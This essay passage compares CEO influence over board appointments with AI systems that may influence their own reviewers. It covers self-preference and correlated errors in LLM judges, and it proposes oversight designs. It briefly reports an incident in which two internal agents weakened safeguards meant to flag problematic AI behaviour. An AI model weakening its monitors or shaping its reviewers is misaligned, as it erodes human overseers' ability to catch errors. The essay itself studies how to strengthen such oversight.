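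Their estimate for duality is also imprecise. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with no effect and with quite a large one. A true value near the top of that range would cancel more than half of the average sensitivity.

The lower rate of forced exits has two ordinary explanations, so it is weaker evidence of protection than it looks. First, CEOs who also chair the board have often passed their probation, so one would expect boards to dismiss fewer of them. Second, only departures before age 60 count as forced. In the 1988 data, the median age was 58.5 for CEOs who were also chair and 53 for those with a separate chair. Many dual CEOs were therefore close to the cutoff, and Coles and colleagues did not control for age.

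### Did CEOs take the chair instead after 2002?

When the exchange rules made it harder to get a less independent board, CEOs may have asked for the chair instead. Over the whole period in Graham and colleagues' study, each extra year in office raised the chance that a CEO was also chair by 2.2 percentage points. After 2002, the yearly increase was about half a percentage point larger, while the link between tenure and board independence faded. Graham and colleagues interpret this as substitution, which fits Hermalin and Weisbach's argument that reforms will change little if they don't alter the bargaining between CEO and board.

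Data from a longer period give this some support. Graham and colleagues split the century into three periods and found that the link between CEO tenure and chairing the board grew stronger as the link between CEO tenure and board independence grew weaker.

But combined roles were becoming less common overall, falling from 70% of S&P 1500 companies in 1996 to about 55% in 2009, according to the draft on the trade agreement. If boards began making new CEOs wait to become chair, time in office would predict the title more strongly even though no CEO had gained any power. Something like this has happened. In the 1988 sample, 64% of CEOs with less than a year in the job were already chair. In 2025, only three of the 65 new CEOs in the S&P 500 got both jobs at once, according to Marchis-Mouren. It isn't clear how much of that change came before 2011, when Graham and colleagues' data end, so both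 explanations remain open.

Shareholders may not have lost out if CEOs did swap one kind of influence for another. *CEO Duality and Firm Performance: Does Economic Policy Uncertainty Mediate the Relation?* reports that the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms reduced performance at companies where different people were CEO and chair in 2001, and reduced it less where one person held both roles. But this finding covers CEOs who already chaired the board, not those who became chair later.

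### How common is it now?

In 2025 the CEO also chaired the board at 42% of S&P 500 companies, down from 47% in 2020. Marchis-Mouren reports that 39% had an independent chair, and most of the others with separate roles had a founder or former CEO as chair. In the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies, 34% combined the roles and just over 46% had an independent chair. FCLTGlobal's *CEO Tenure is More Important than the CEO-Chair Debate* (2026) gives a figure slightly higher than 42% for large companies, with 46% of "S&P firms" combining the roles at the end of 2025. FCLTGlobal also found that CEOs with both jobs stay longer.

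The share of S&P 500 companies whose CEO also chaired the board fell from about 77% around 2001 to just over half in 2016, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chairman and CEO* (2016). Independent chairs, meaning people who had never been executives of the company, were still unusual well into this decline. *Separation Anxiety* (2014) puts them at 13% in 2007 and 23% in 2012.

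British companies usually separate the roles of CEO and chair. IE University's *CEO Duality* reports that only about 15% of listed companies there combined them in 2021, and that Germany bans the practice. The share is probably even lower among large British companies, since a British executive told Knowledge at Wharton as early as 2004 that virtually all companies in Britain had separate roles.

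US shareholders regularly vote on proposals for an independent chair and nearly always reject them. Average support stayed in the low 30% range from 2020 to 2025, and only three proposals passed, two in 2020 and one in 2021. Support averaged 36% in 2009, so it has not grown even as companies have moved towards having an independent chair. The number of proposals rose sharply in 2023, then fell in 2024 and 2025. Two individual shareholders, John Chevedden and Kenneth Steiner, together filed 206 of the proposals.

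These proposals fail in large part because the biggest fund managers usually don't support them. Vanguard generally votes against them and BlackRock doesn't usually back them, though both make exceptions for companies with serious governance problems. Both accept a strong lead independent director as an alternative. The two main firms that advise shareholders on voting are more supportive. ISS generally recommends voting for the proposals, and Glass Lewis usually backs those it considers well drafted.

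## Which rules and practices limit a CEO's hold on appointments?

Having someone other than the CEO chair the board changes who runs the meetings, but not how directors are chosen. Other remedies change who searches for directors, how long they stay, who can propose them, or what shareholders know about them. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and tenure limits can make a board more co-opted.

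### Independent nominating committees

An independent nominating committee is meant to keep the CEO out of the search for directors. The best evidence that it helps still comes from Guo and Masulis, who found that CEO dismissals followed performance more closely at companies that had to make this committee fully independent. Britain is less strict. The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* for listed companies calls only for a majority of independent members, so a CEO can sit on the committee.

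*The Nominating Committee Process* (Clune, Hermanson and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with 20 nominating committee members at US listed companies. The CEO's influence ranged from very little to "near total control by the CEO", about a decade after the exchange rules were meant to end it. Many of the members had professional or personal ties to the CEO. Some committees used search firms and a grid showing which skills the board lacked, while others used neither. Nearly all of them wanted "chemistry" between a new director and the rest of the board.

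Twenty interviews can't show how common CEO control is. But 16 of the 20 interviewees chaired their committees, and they had little reason to exaggerate the CEO's influence, since it reflects badly on them.

Directors still value chemistry when choosing new colleagues. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Of these, 81% rated fit with the board's culture and ways of working as very important in their next candidate, while only 27% said the same of specialised expertise. Yet among directors who wanted a colleague replaced, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier.

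Some attention to fit is reasonable, because a board whose members can't work together will not supervise anyone well. But on a heavily co-opted board, fitting in means getting on with people who joined under the CEO. The committee can then choose another congenial director even if the CEO says nothing.

Committees could guard against this by agreeing on a shortlist before the CEO hears any names, and by comparing candidates with a written list of skills before discussing personal chemistry. The UK code also recommends using open advertising or a search firm for most appointments, and disclosing any other connection the firm has with the company or its directors. Disclosure would reveal when a search firm depends on the company for other business, but it would do less to limit the appointment of the CEO's own contacts, since candidates chosen by search firms in the US had direct ties to the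 CEO almost as often as those chosen by independent directors.

### The nine-year test

Tenure limits create vacancies that would not otherwise exist. The UK code includes more than nine years on the board among the circumstances that are likely to impair, or could appear to impair, a director's independence. The board can still call such a director independent if it explains why. Under the code, at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent. The chair should also leave after nine years on the board, although the code allows a limited extension.

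The test is meant to address the concern that directors grow too familiar with the executives. But it is based on years on the board and doesn't account for whether the director or the CEO arrived first.

Directors who joined the board before the CEO took office have served longer than the CEO, so all of them fail the nine-year test once the CEO has been in office for nine years. Unless the board makes an exception, every director it counts as independent is then co-opted, and non-co-opted independence is zero.

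Suppose a board has ten seats, one held by the CEO, who doesn't count as co-opted. The other nine directors joined before the CEO took office, one a year. Under a strict nine-year limit, the longest-serving director leaves each year and a new one arrives.

For comparison, Bates, Becher and Wilson (2016), in *Performance-Based Turnover on Corporate Boards*, found that about 7.6% of non-executive directors left US boards each year between 2000 and 2011, not counting deaths. On a nine-seat board, that is roughly two departures every three years. The table shows how many of the original nine directors would remain on average, with co-option in brackets. In the two columns without a limit, all directors, including the new ones, are equally likely to leave.

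| CEO's years in office | No limit, US average pace | No limit, one departure a year | Nine-year limit, one departure a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.1 (0.19) | 6.3 (0.27) | 6 (0.3) |
| 6 | 5.6 (0.34) | 4.4 (0.46) | 3 (0.6) |
| 9 | 4.4 (0.46) | 3.1 (0.59) | 0 (0.9) |

The limit speeds up departures and determines their order. Even if one director leaves each year in both cases, about three of the original nine remain after nine years without the limit, while none remain with it. The board with the limit might still report that 90% of its members are independent.

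Directors do not leave at random either. Bates and colleagues found that those who had joined under the current CEO were less likely to leave. Boards without a limit may therefore lose their earlier directors faster than the table suggests. The limit adds to an existing shift toward directors who joined under the current CEO.

There isn't much evidence that a fixed limit on director tenure improves supervision. The results in *Zombie Board* are a reason to avoid very stale boards, but they don't support a nine-year limit for each director. In Celentano's simulations, a nine-year limit barely raised shareholder value. If Coles and colleagues are right that directors who predate the CEO are the strictest monitors, the limit removes the last of them just when a long-serving CEO has gained the most influence.

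The UK code doesn't force directors to leave after nine years. On a ten-member board with a chair, a CEO and eight other non-executive directors, five of the eight have to count as independent, so the other three could stay longer. But the audit committee, which checks the accounts, should consist only of independent directors. The long-serving directors, who owe the CEO least, could not sit on it unless the board explains why it still considers them independent.

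Companies can also depart from the code if they give reasons, though the reasons are sometimes thin. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* noted that some companies had kept a chair beyond nine years because of the chair's valuable experience or knowledge, which the FRC said one would expect any board member to have. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported that 39 of 100 companies had departed from at least one provision, up from 25 the year before. The chair's tenure was among the most common departures, and the quality of explanations was still inconsistent.

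A long-serving chair may be the CEO's oldest ally or the only person left who remembers the other candidates for the CEO's job. A rule aimed at co-option would distinguish between the two, for example by letting three directors appointed before the CEO took office stay until the CEO leaves. In the table, that would keep co-option at 0.6 after nine years instead of 0.9. However, under a CEO like Nvidia's Huang, these three might serve for a very long time, and their knowledge of the business could go out of date.

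### Seats that outside investors fill

Shareholders can also propose directors. A dissident shareholder may run candidates against the board's slate, or the company may offer the dissident a seat or two to avoid a contested election. Some investors hold a special class of shares that entitles them to elect their own directors.

The universal proxy card, in use in the US since 2022, changed how shareholders vote in contested board elections. Most shareholders vote by proxy, sending in their choices instead of attending the meeting. In the past, each side sent out its own card, and a shareholder could normally return only one. Now each side's card lists all the candidates, so a shareholder can choose, for example, eight of the board's nominees and two of the dissident's. This makes it easier to replace one or two weak directors without giving the dissident control of the board. The card makes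 no difference when nobody runs against the board's nominees, and a dissident still has to pay for a campaign.

Outside investors seem to make directors' seats less secure. Bates and colleagues studied 281,062 director-years (one director on one board for one year). Directors at companies whose share returns were in the worst 25%, compared with their industry, were 1.0 percentage point more likely to leave the following year. Directors were nearly three times as likely to leave after relatively poor performance if the company had an active blockholder, an investor with a large stake who tries to influence the company. The effect was still substantial when they tried to account for how such investors choose their targets.

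The threat of losing a seat may make directors more willing to act against a failing CEO. But these results concern the directors who left, and a departure helps only if a suitable replacement takes the seat. Companies that had done badly typically hired replacements no better than the directors they lost. A replacement chosen in the usual way is also co-opted, so pressure from an investor can raise co-option even if the CEO never wanted the old director to go.

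A director whose seat is tied to a class of shares is harder to remove. Under the Delaware Code, which governs many large US companies, a majority of the votes can normally remove a director without giving a reason. But if one class of shares elected the director, only the holders of that class can do so, not the CEO or the other shareholders.

The rest of the board may still try to sideline such a director, perhaps by discussing important business elsewhere. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), a Delaware judge and a lawyer, reviewed cases in which board majorities had gone too far in restricting directors chosen by investors, and others in which those directors had overstepped. Under Delaware law, all directors should take part in the board's deliberations, and Laster and Zeberkiewicz warn majorities to think carefully before excluding anyone from fundamental decisions.

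An investor's director may be free of the CEO but loyal to the investor, who might want a quick sale that other shareholders would regret. Bloomberg Law's *So You've Got a Shareholder-Nominated Director* advises company lawyers on questions such as whether the director may pass confidential information to the investor and when to treat the director as lacking independence in a major transaction. The UK code lists "represents a significant shareholder" among the circumstances that may impair independence, but does not list joining the board under the current CEO. A British board therefore has to justify calling an investor's representative independent, but need not do so for a director the CEO suggested.

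### Publishing who was there first

A company could state in its annual report how many of its directors joined the board before the CEO took office. This would better inform shareholders when they vote on directors, but the search for candidates is over by then.

Neither the UK code nor the US exchanges' independence tests includes such a figure, though the code requires companies to name the directors they consider independent and describe how they make appointments. Investors and voting advisers can already work out the number from company filings, so official disclosure would mainly save them that work and make the number harder to ignore.

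Some investors already seem to care whether a director joined before the CEO, judging by how share prices reacted to directors' sudden deaths. Shareholders might therefore use the figure, but the price reactions don't show that publishing it would change how boards behave.

If the figure became a target, boards could improve it without supervising any better. A board might keep an elderly director who rarely speaks, because he joined before the CEO. Or it might give a future CEO a board seat two years early, and any directors they help recruit in that time will count as predating the CEO. An activist's directors also count as co-opted, so the figure alone would make a board look worse for some of the few appointments the CEO didn't control.

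For these reasons it would be better to publish the number with the name of whoever proposed each director. The SEC already has a rule on disclosing that name, but the name was missing for most appointments in Ferri and colleagues' data. Shareholders would probably learn more if the SEC enforced this rule than if it added a new one.

### Delaware's treatment of the CEO's nominees

Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if they think the board has harmed it, for example by overpaying the CEO. Normally they must first ask the board to bring the case itself. Delaware's courts excuse them from asking if at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially, so whether shareholders can skip this step often depends on which directors the court considers independent.

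Courts have given little weight to how a director got the seat. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), a shareholder of Meyers challenged the company's employment agreement with Fink, who owned 47% of its shares and had allegedly picked every director. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough to cast doubt on the directors. It wrote that being put forward by those in control is "the usual way a person becomes a corporate director", and it judged directors by how carefully and responsibly they do the job. The court knew that critics would accuse it of ignoring a bias built into American boards, but it wanted specific facts about the particular board.

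In March 2025 Delaware made such challenges harder. Its amended law presumes that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence test. Only "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship can overcome the presumption. Under a separate clause, nomination by someone with a material interest in the transaction "shall not, of itself, be evidence" against a director. The CEO's choice of a director, which was insufficient evidence of bias under *Aronson*, now counts as evidence only if a shareholder can connect it with something else.

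The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 law in *Rutledge v. Clearway* in February 2026. The decision was unanimous, according to Paul Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*. But the case concerned the law's protections for conflicted transactions and, as Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21* explains, whether the law could remove existing claims. The court did not decide how far the presumption of independence reaches.

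A lower court took up that question in June 2026 in *Ayers v. Foley*, in which a shareholder of Fidelity National Financial challenged a special award of shares to the company's founder and chairman. According to Ervine (2026), in *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness*, the board had found nine of its 11 directors independent under the exchange rules. The court ruled that the presumption of disinterestedness also applies when it decides whether shareholders must ask the board to sue. Bouchard, Darby and Lu, in *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, conclude that this makes such challenges materially harder for shareholders.

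Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)'s Heightened Director* describes a case in which three directors had served with the chairman on the boards of several related companies, invested alongside him in professional sports teams, and collected board fees for ten years. The court considered all these ties together and found too little to suggest that the directors could not be objective. It read "substantial" as referring to a tie's importance, so a long list of minor ties is not enough. A separate claim over pay the directors had awarded themselves went ahead against those who had approved it.

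*Ayers* involved a chairman, not a CEO, and the Supreme Court could still take a narrower view. But for now, the decision gives more weight to a stock exchange test that ignores who proposed a director and when the director joined. Because the board applies that test to its own members, a board made up entirely of people who joined under the CEO can declare most of them independent. A shareholder who disagrees has to find substantial facts about their relationships with the CEO, which company filings seldom contain.

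## What does this imply for an AI system that influences its own reviewers?

An AI developer that uses one model to check another's plans must decide who picks the checker, much as a company must decide who picks its directors. In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed an "open agency", which divides large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, among many AI systems. Some models produce a range of plans, others criticise the plans and help to select one, and others carry it out in small steps under separate monitoring. The model that produces a plan is the proposer, and the model or person that judges it is a reviewer.

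Drexler expects this division between proposer and reviewer to make imperfect safety methods work better, partly because the proposer must write its plans where others can read them. He wants the evaluation to be "diverse, independent", but stresses that the design describes roles, not the systems that fill them. A developer could therefore have a proposer and a reviewer on paper while using the same model for both. Stock exchange rules have a similar gap, since a board can pass their independence test regardless of how its directors were appointed.

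### Three routes of influence

The most familiar way for an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) to influence its reviewers is to help select them. It might choose which model checks its code, or draw up the shortlist, much as a CEO recommends directors. Even without bad intent, an agent that prefers reviewers whose comments are quick to deal with will drift towards lenient ones.

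An AI proposer can also influence its reviewer through training. Developers often train models on text or ratings from another model because that is cheaper than paying people. If they use the proposer's past verdicts as the correct answers, the reviewer learns to repeat the proposer's mistakes. A CEO can brief a new director but has far less control over what the director knows.

The last route is shared origin. Developers usually adapt one large general model, the base model, to many jobs. If the proposer and reviewer have the same base model, they learned from the same text and probably have many of the same gaps, even though the proposer did nothing to cause this.

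### Why this is a practical question now

Agents now do enough unsupervised work for this to matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increase may not reflect ability alone.

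Some of this work could affect future reviewers. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems. If one of those runs produces a reviewer, a model closely related to the proposer may have helped to make it. EconoTimes also notes an October incident report in which OpenAI said two internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

The amount of work to check is also growing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In October, OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and its consequences, and it revised fourteen others. People who can't read everything their agents produce will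 be tempted to have another model read it.

AI models already help assess their own contributions. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI points out that this estimate relied partly on Claude's ratings.

### Do models favour their own work?

Researchers call a model that assesses other models' answers a judge. In 2024, Panickssery and co-authors showed that judges could recognise text they had written, such as news summaries, and favoured it.

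Current models do something similar. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four companies answer 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best (1) to worst (8) without seeing who had written them. For every answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

$$\text{Bias} = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from the author's own judge}$$

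A positive figure means that a judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, so a model doesn't look biased just because it writes good answers. All eight judges had a positive figure, and the average was 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a smaller bias of 0.97, but the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0, so its bias could hardly have been larger.

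Hiding names, the obvious safeguard, does little to reduce the bias. The judges were biased even when they didn't know who had written what, and revealing the names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. Without the marking criteria, the bias was still 1.26 places. The judges were apparently responding to something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it used. It isn't yet clear whose rankings were better, because the study's review by physicians is unfinished.

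Labels evidently matter in some settings, though model names made little difference to the medical rankings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of free text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges saw no labels, which fits an explanation based on style, since a bare selection has little style to recognise. But the labels "self" and "other" alone raised and lowered scores, regardless of who had made the selection.

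*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that a model that gets a hard question wrong and misses the error in its own answer might miss the same error in anyone's. To show self-preference, researchers therefore have to compare how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a similar one from an equally able model. A bad plan gets through whether the reviewer favours its own work or can't see the error. A different reviewer of the same ability would remove the favouritism but might still miss the error.

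### Is a different model enough?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. They needed a measure of resemblance that doesn't just reward accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, even if their errors are unrelated. They match on 82% by chance. A standard measure subtracts this:

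$$k = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, $k$ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for how confident each model is and whether two wrong answers are the same.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge passed more answers from models similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and pass rate. Some of that reflects ability, since capable models tend to resemble capable judges. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, one large Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher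 on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%).

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four families of freely downloadable models favoured candidates from their own family, even though no judge marked its own output. They gave these candidates 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge per token (a word or part of one). Adjusting for this predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, so much of the favouritism may be a preference for familiar text, although this is only a correlation.

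These judges were older and rather erratic. Swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict 55% of the time, so Awuni and colleagues averaged over both orders. They found that the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between families. A proposer that could choose its panel would therefore have some power over the verdict.

Training can create a similar tie. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) reported that judges favour models trained on the judge's own data. The influence runs from reviewer to proposer, the opposite direction from co-option. Because the reviewer existed first, a rule based only on dates would miss this tie.

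### Three reviewers with one blind spot

A reviewer with no favourites can still fail to see what is wrong with a plan. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws, and one objection is enough to stop a plan. If their misses are independent, all three miss a flaw with probability

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, a tenth of all flaws that none of them can see. Each still misses 20% overall, so each must miss one in nine of the remaining flaws. The chance that all three miss a flaw becomes

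$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

About 10% of flaws now get through, nearly 13 times as many as before, although each reviewer would do just as well if tested alone. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot bring the figure below 10%. Replacing one of the three with a worse reviewer, which misses 30% of flaws but whose misses are unrelated to the others', brings it down to 3.3%.

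Independence helps far more when a single reviewer can stop a plan. If two objections are needed, 10.4% of flaws get through with independent reviewers and 13.1% with the blind spot.

The proposer may have the same blind spot as the reviewers, particularly if it shares a base model with them. Suppose its first draft contains 100 flaws, and it checks the draft as well as any reviewer would, removing 80. Of the 20 left, ten are in the blind spot. Each reviewer will miss those ten and about one of the others, or 56% of the total, and all three together will miss half. A reviewer that missed 20% of flaws in testing thus misses more than half of the flaws in the plans it receives.

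### How much do real reviewers' errors overlap?

The shared blind spot in this example implies a correlation of 0.44 between any two reviewers' misses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same average correlation among the errors of six leading models on a test of judging. For three of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, it was 0.56, and these three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. A common formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

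$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For the three judges this gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

Larger panels aren't much better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it contradicts it. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges, and it did no better than its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges.

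Choosing reviewers from different companies may not help much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any difference for leading models, with a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Google models. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which may be part of the reason.

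Mixing strong and weak models produced more independence, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small, freely downloadable one. But the more independent panel wasn't always more accurate. On one of the two tests, a mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On the other, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

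### Where the comparison with boards breaks down

The studies of boards don't settle why directors are lenient with a CEO, but the fraud evidence pointed more towards gratitude than similarity. The evidence on AI reviewers points more towards similarity, since the judges in these experiments favoured text like their own even though they had no seat or fee to protect. The research on boards therefore can't show that an AI reviewer will be lenient because a proposer chose it. None of the AI experiments tested that either, and most of them used short answers, which are much easier to judge than a long plan.

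Shared training may also tie AI reviewers together more closely than anything ties a board. Two directors who went to the same university have since had decades of different experience, while two models built on the same base share most of what they know. Kohli's estimates for human annotators on the same tasks are the equivalent of between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. (The comparison flatters the humans, because the correct answer was by definition the majority view of 100 of them.)

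On the other hand, AI reviewers are far easier to test than boards, since no one can rerun a board's decision to keep a CEO. A developer can plant a known error in a plan, give a reviewer versions with and without it, and repeat this as often as it likes. The planted errors must resemble the ones the proposer leaves in its plans, or the test will show the 20% from the example when the true figure is 56%. Errors that people or unrelated models found in the proposer's past plans would be a good source.

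Developers can also run the randomised trial that board researchers lack. They could randomly assign plans to reviewers chosen by the proposer or to reviewers drawn by lot, then compare how many planted errors each group misses. They would need about 290 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

Such tests can be cheap. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measures self-preference by comparing answers of equal quality. Having models score the answers cost about $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. A reviewer that fails is also easy to replace, since it has no contract or allies on the board, but it is hard to find a replacement with different blind spots.

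A reviewer close to the proposer may correctly interpret a complicated plan that an outsider would misread, and may spot the errors that kind of model tends to make. Well-connected directors seem to be most useful at complex companies for a similar reason. A developer could test this by planting errors in difficult plans and checking whether the closer reviewer finds more of them than an outsider does, or just raises fewer objections.

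### Some design suggestions

The suggestions that follow are inferences from this evidence. No experiment has shown that they work.

Developers should freeze at least some reviewers before the proposer exists. Such a reviewer can't have learned from the proposer's outputs, and the proposer can't have helped choose it. This is the nearest equivalent to non-co-opted independence on a board, but predating the proposer guarantees less than predating the CEO does. An older reviewer may share the proposer's base model, or may have generated data used to train the proposer, as in *Preference Leakage*. It will also fall behind as proposers improve. A developer could schedule reviewer replacements in advance and keep an older reviewer on the panel alongside each new one.

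Developers should also record each reviewer's lineage: its base model, which models wrote or filtered its training data, whose ratings it learned from, and who selected it. They should record the same for the proposer, since the proposer and reviewer can each influence the other. Developers can't tell from lineage alone how much two reviewers' errors overlap, because leading models from different companies turned out to be so alike. They should measure the overlap on planted errors and publish it with the record. A somewhat weaker model with different blind spots may be the better choice for a third reviewer, especially if one objection is enough to send a plan to a person.

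An AI system that proposes a plan should have no part in selecting or training its reviewers. A developer could draw the reviewers by lot from a pool that people have approved. The rule is harder to enforce for training in a company where AI agents write much of the code and watch the training runs. It should also apply to copies of the same model and to closely related models, which could otherwise select or train the reviewers in the proposer's place. Nor should any of these models write the marking criteria or the summaries that reviewers read, because a reviewer that sees only the proposer's account of a plan is like a director who gets all their board papers from the CEO.
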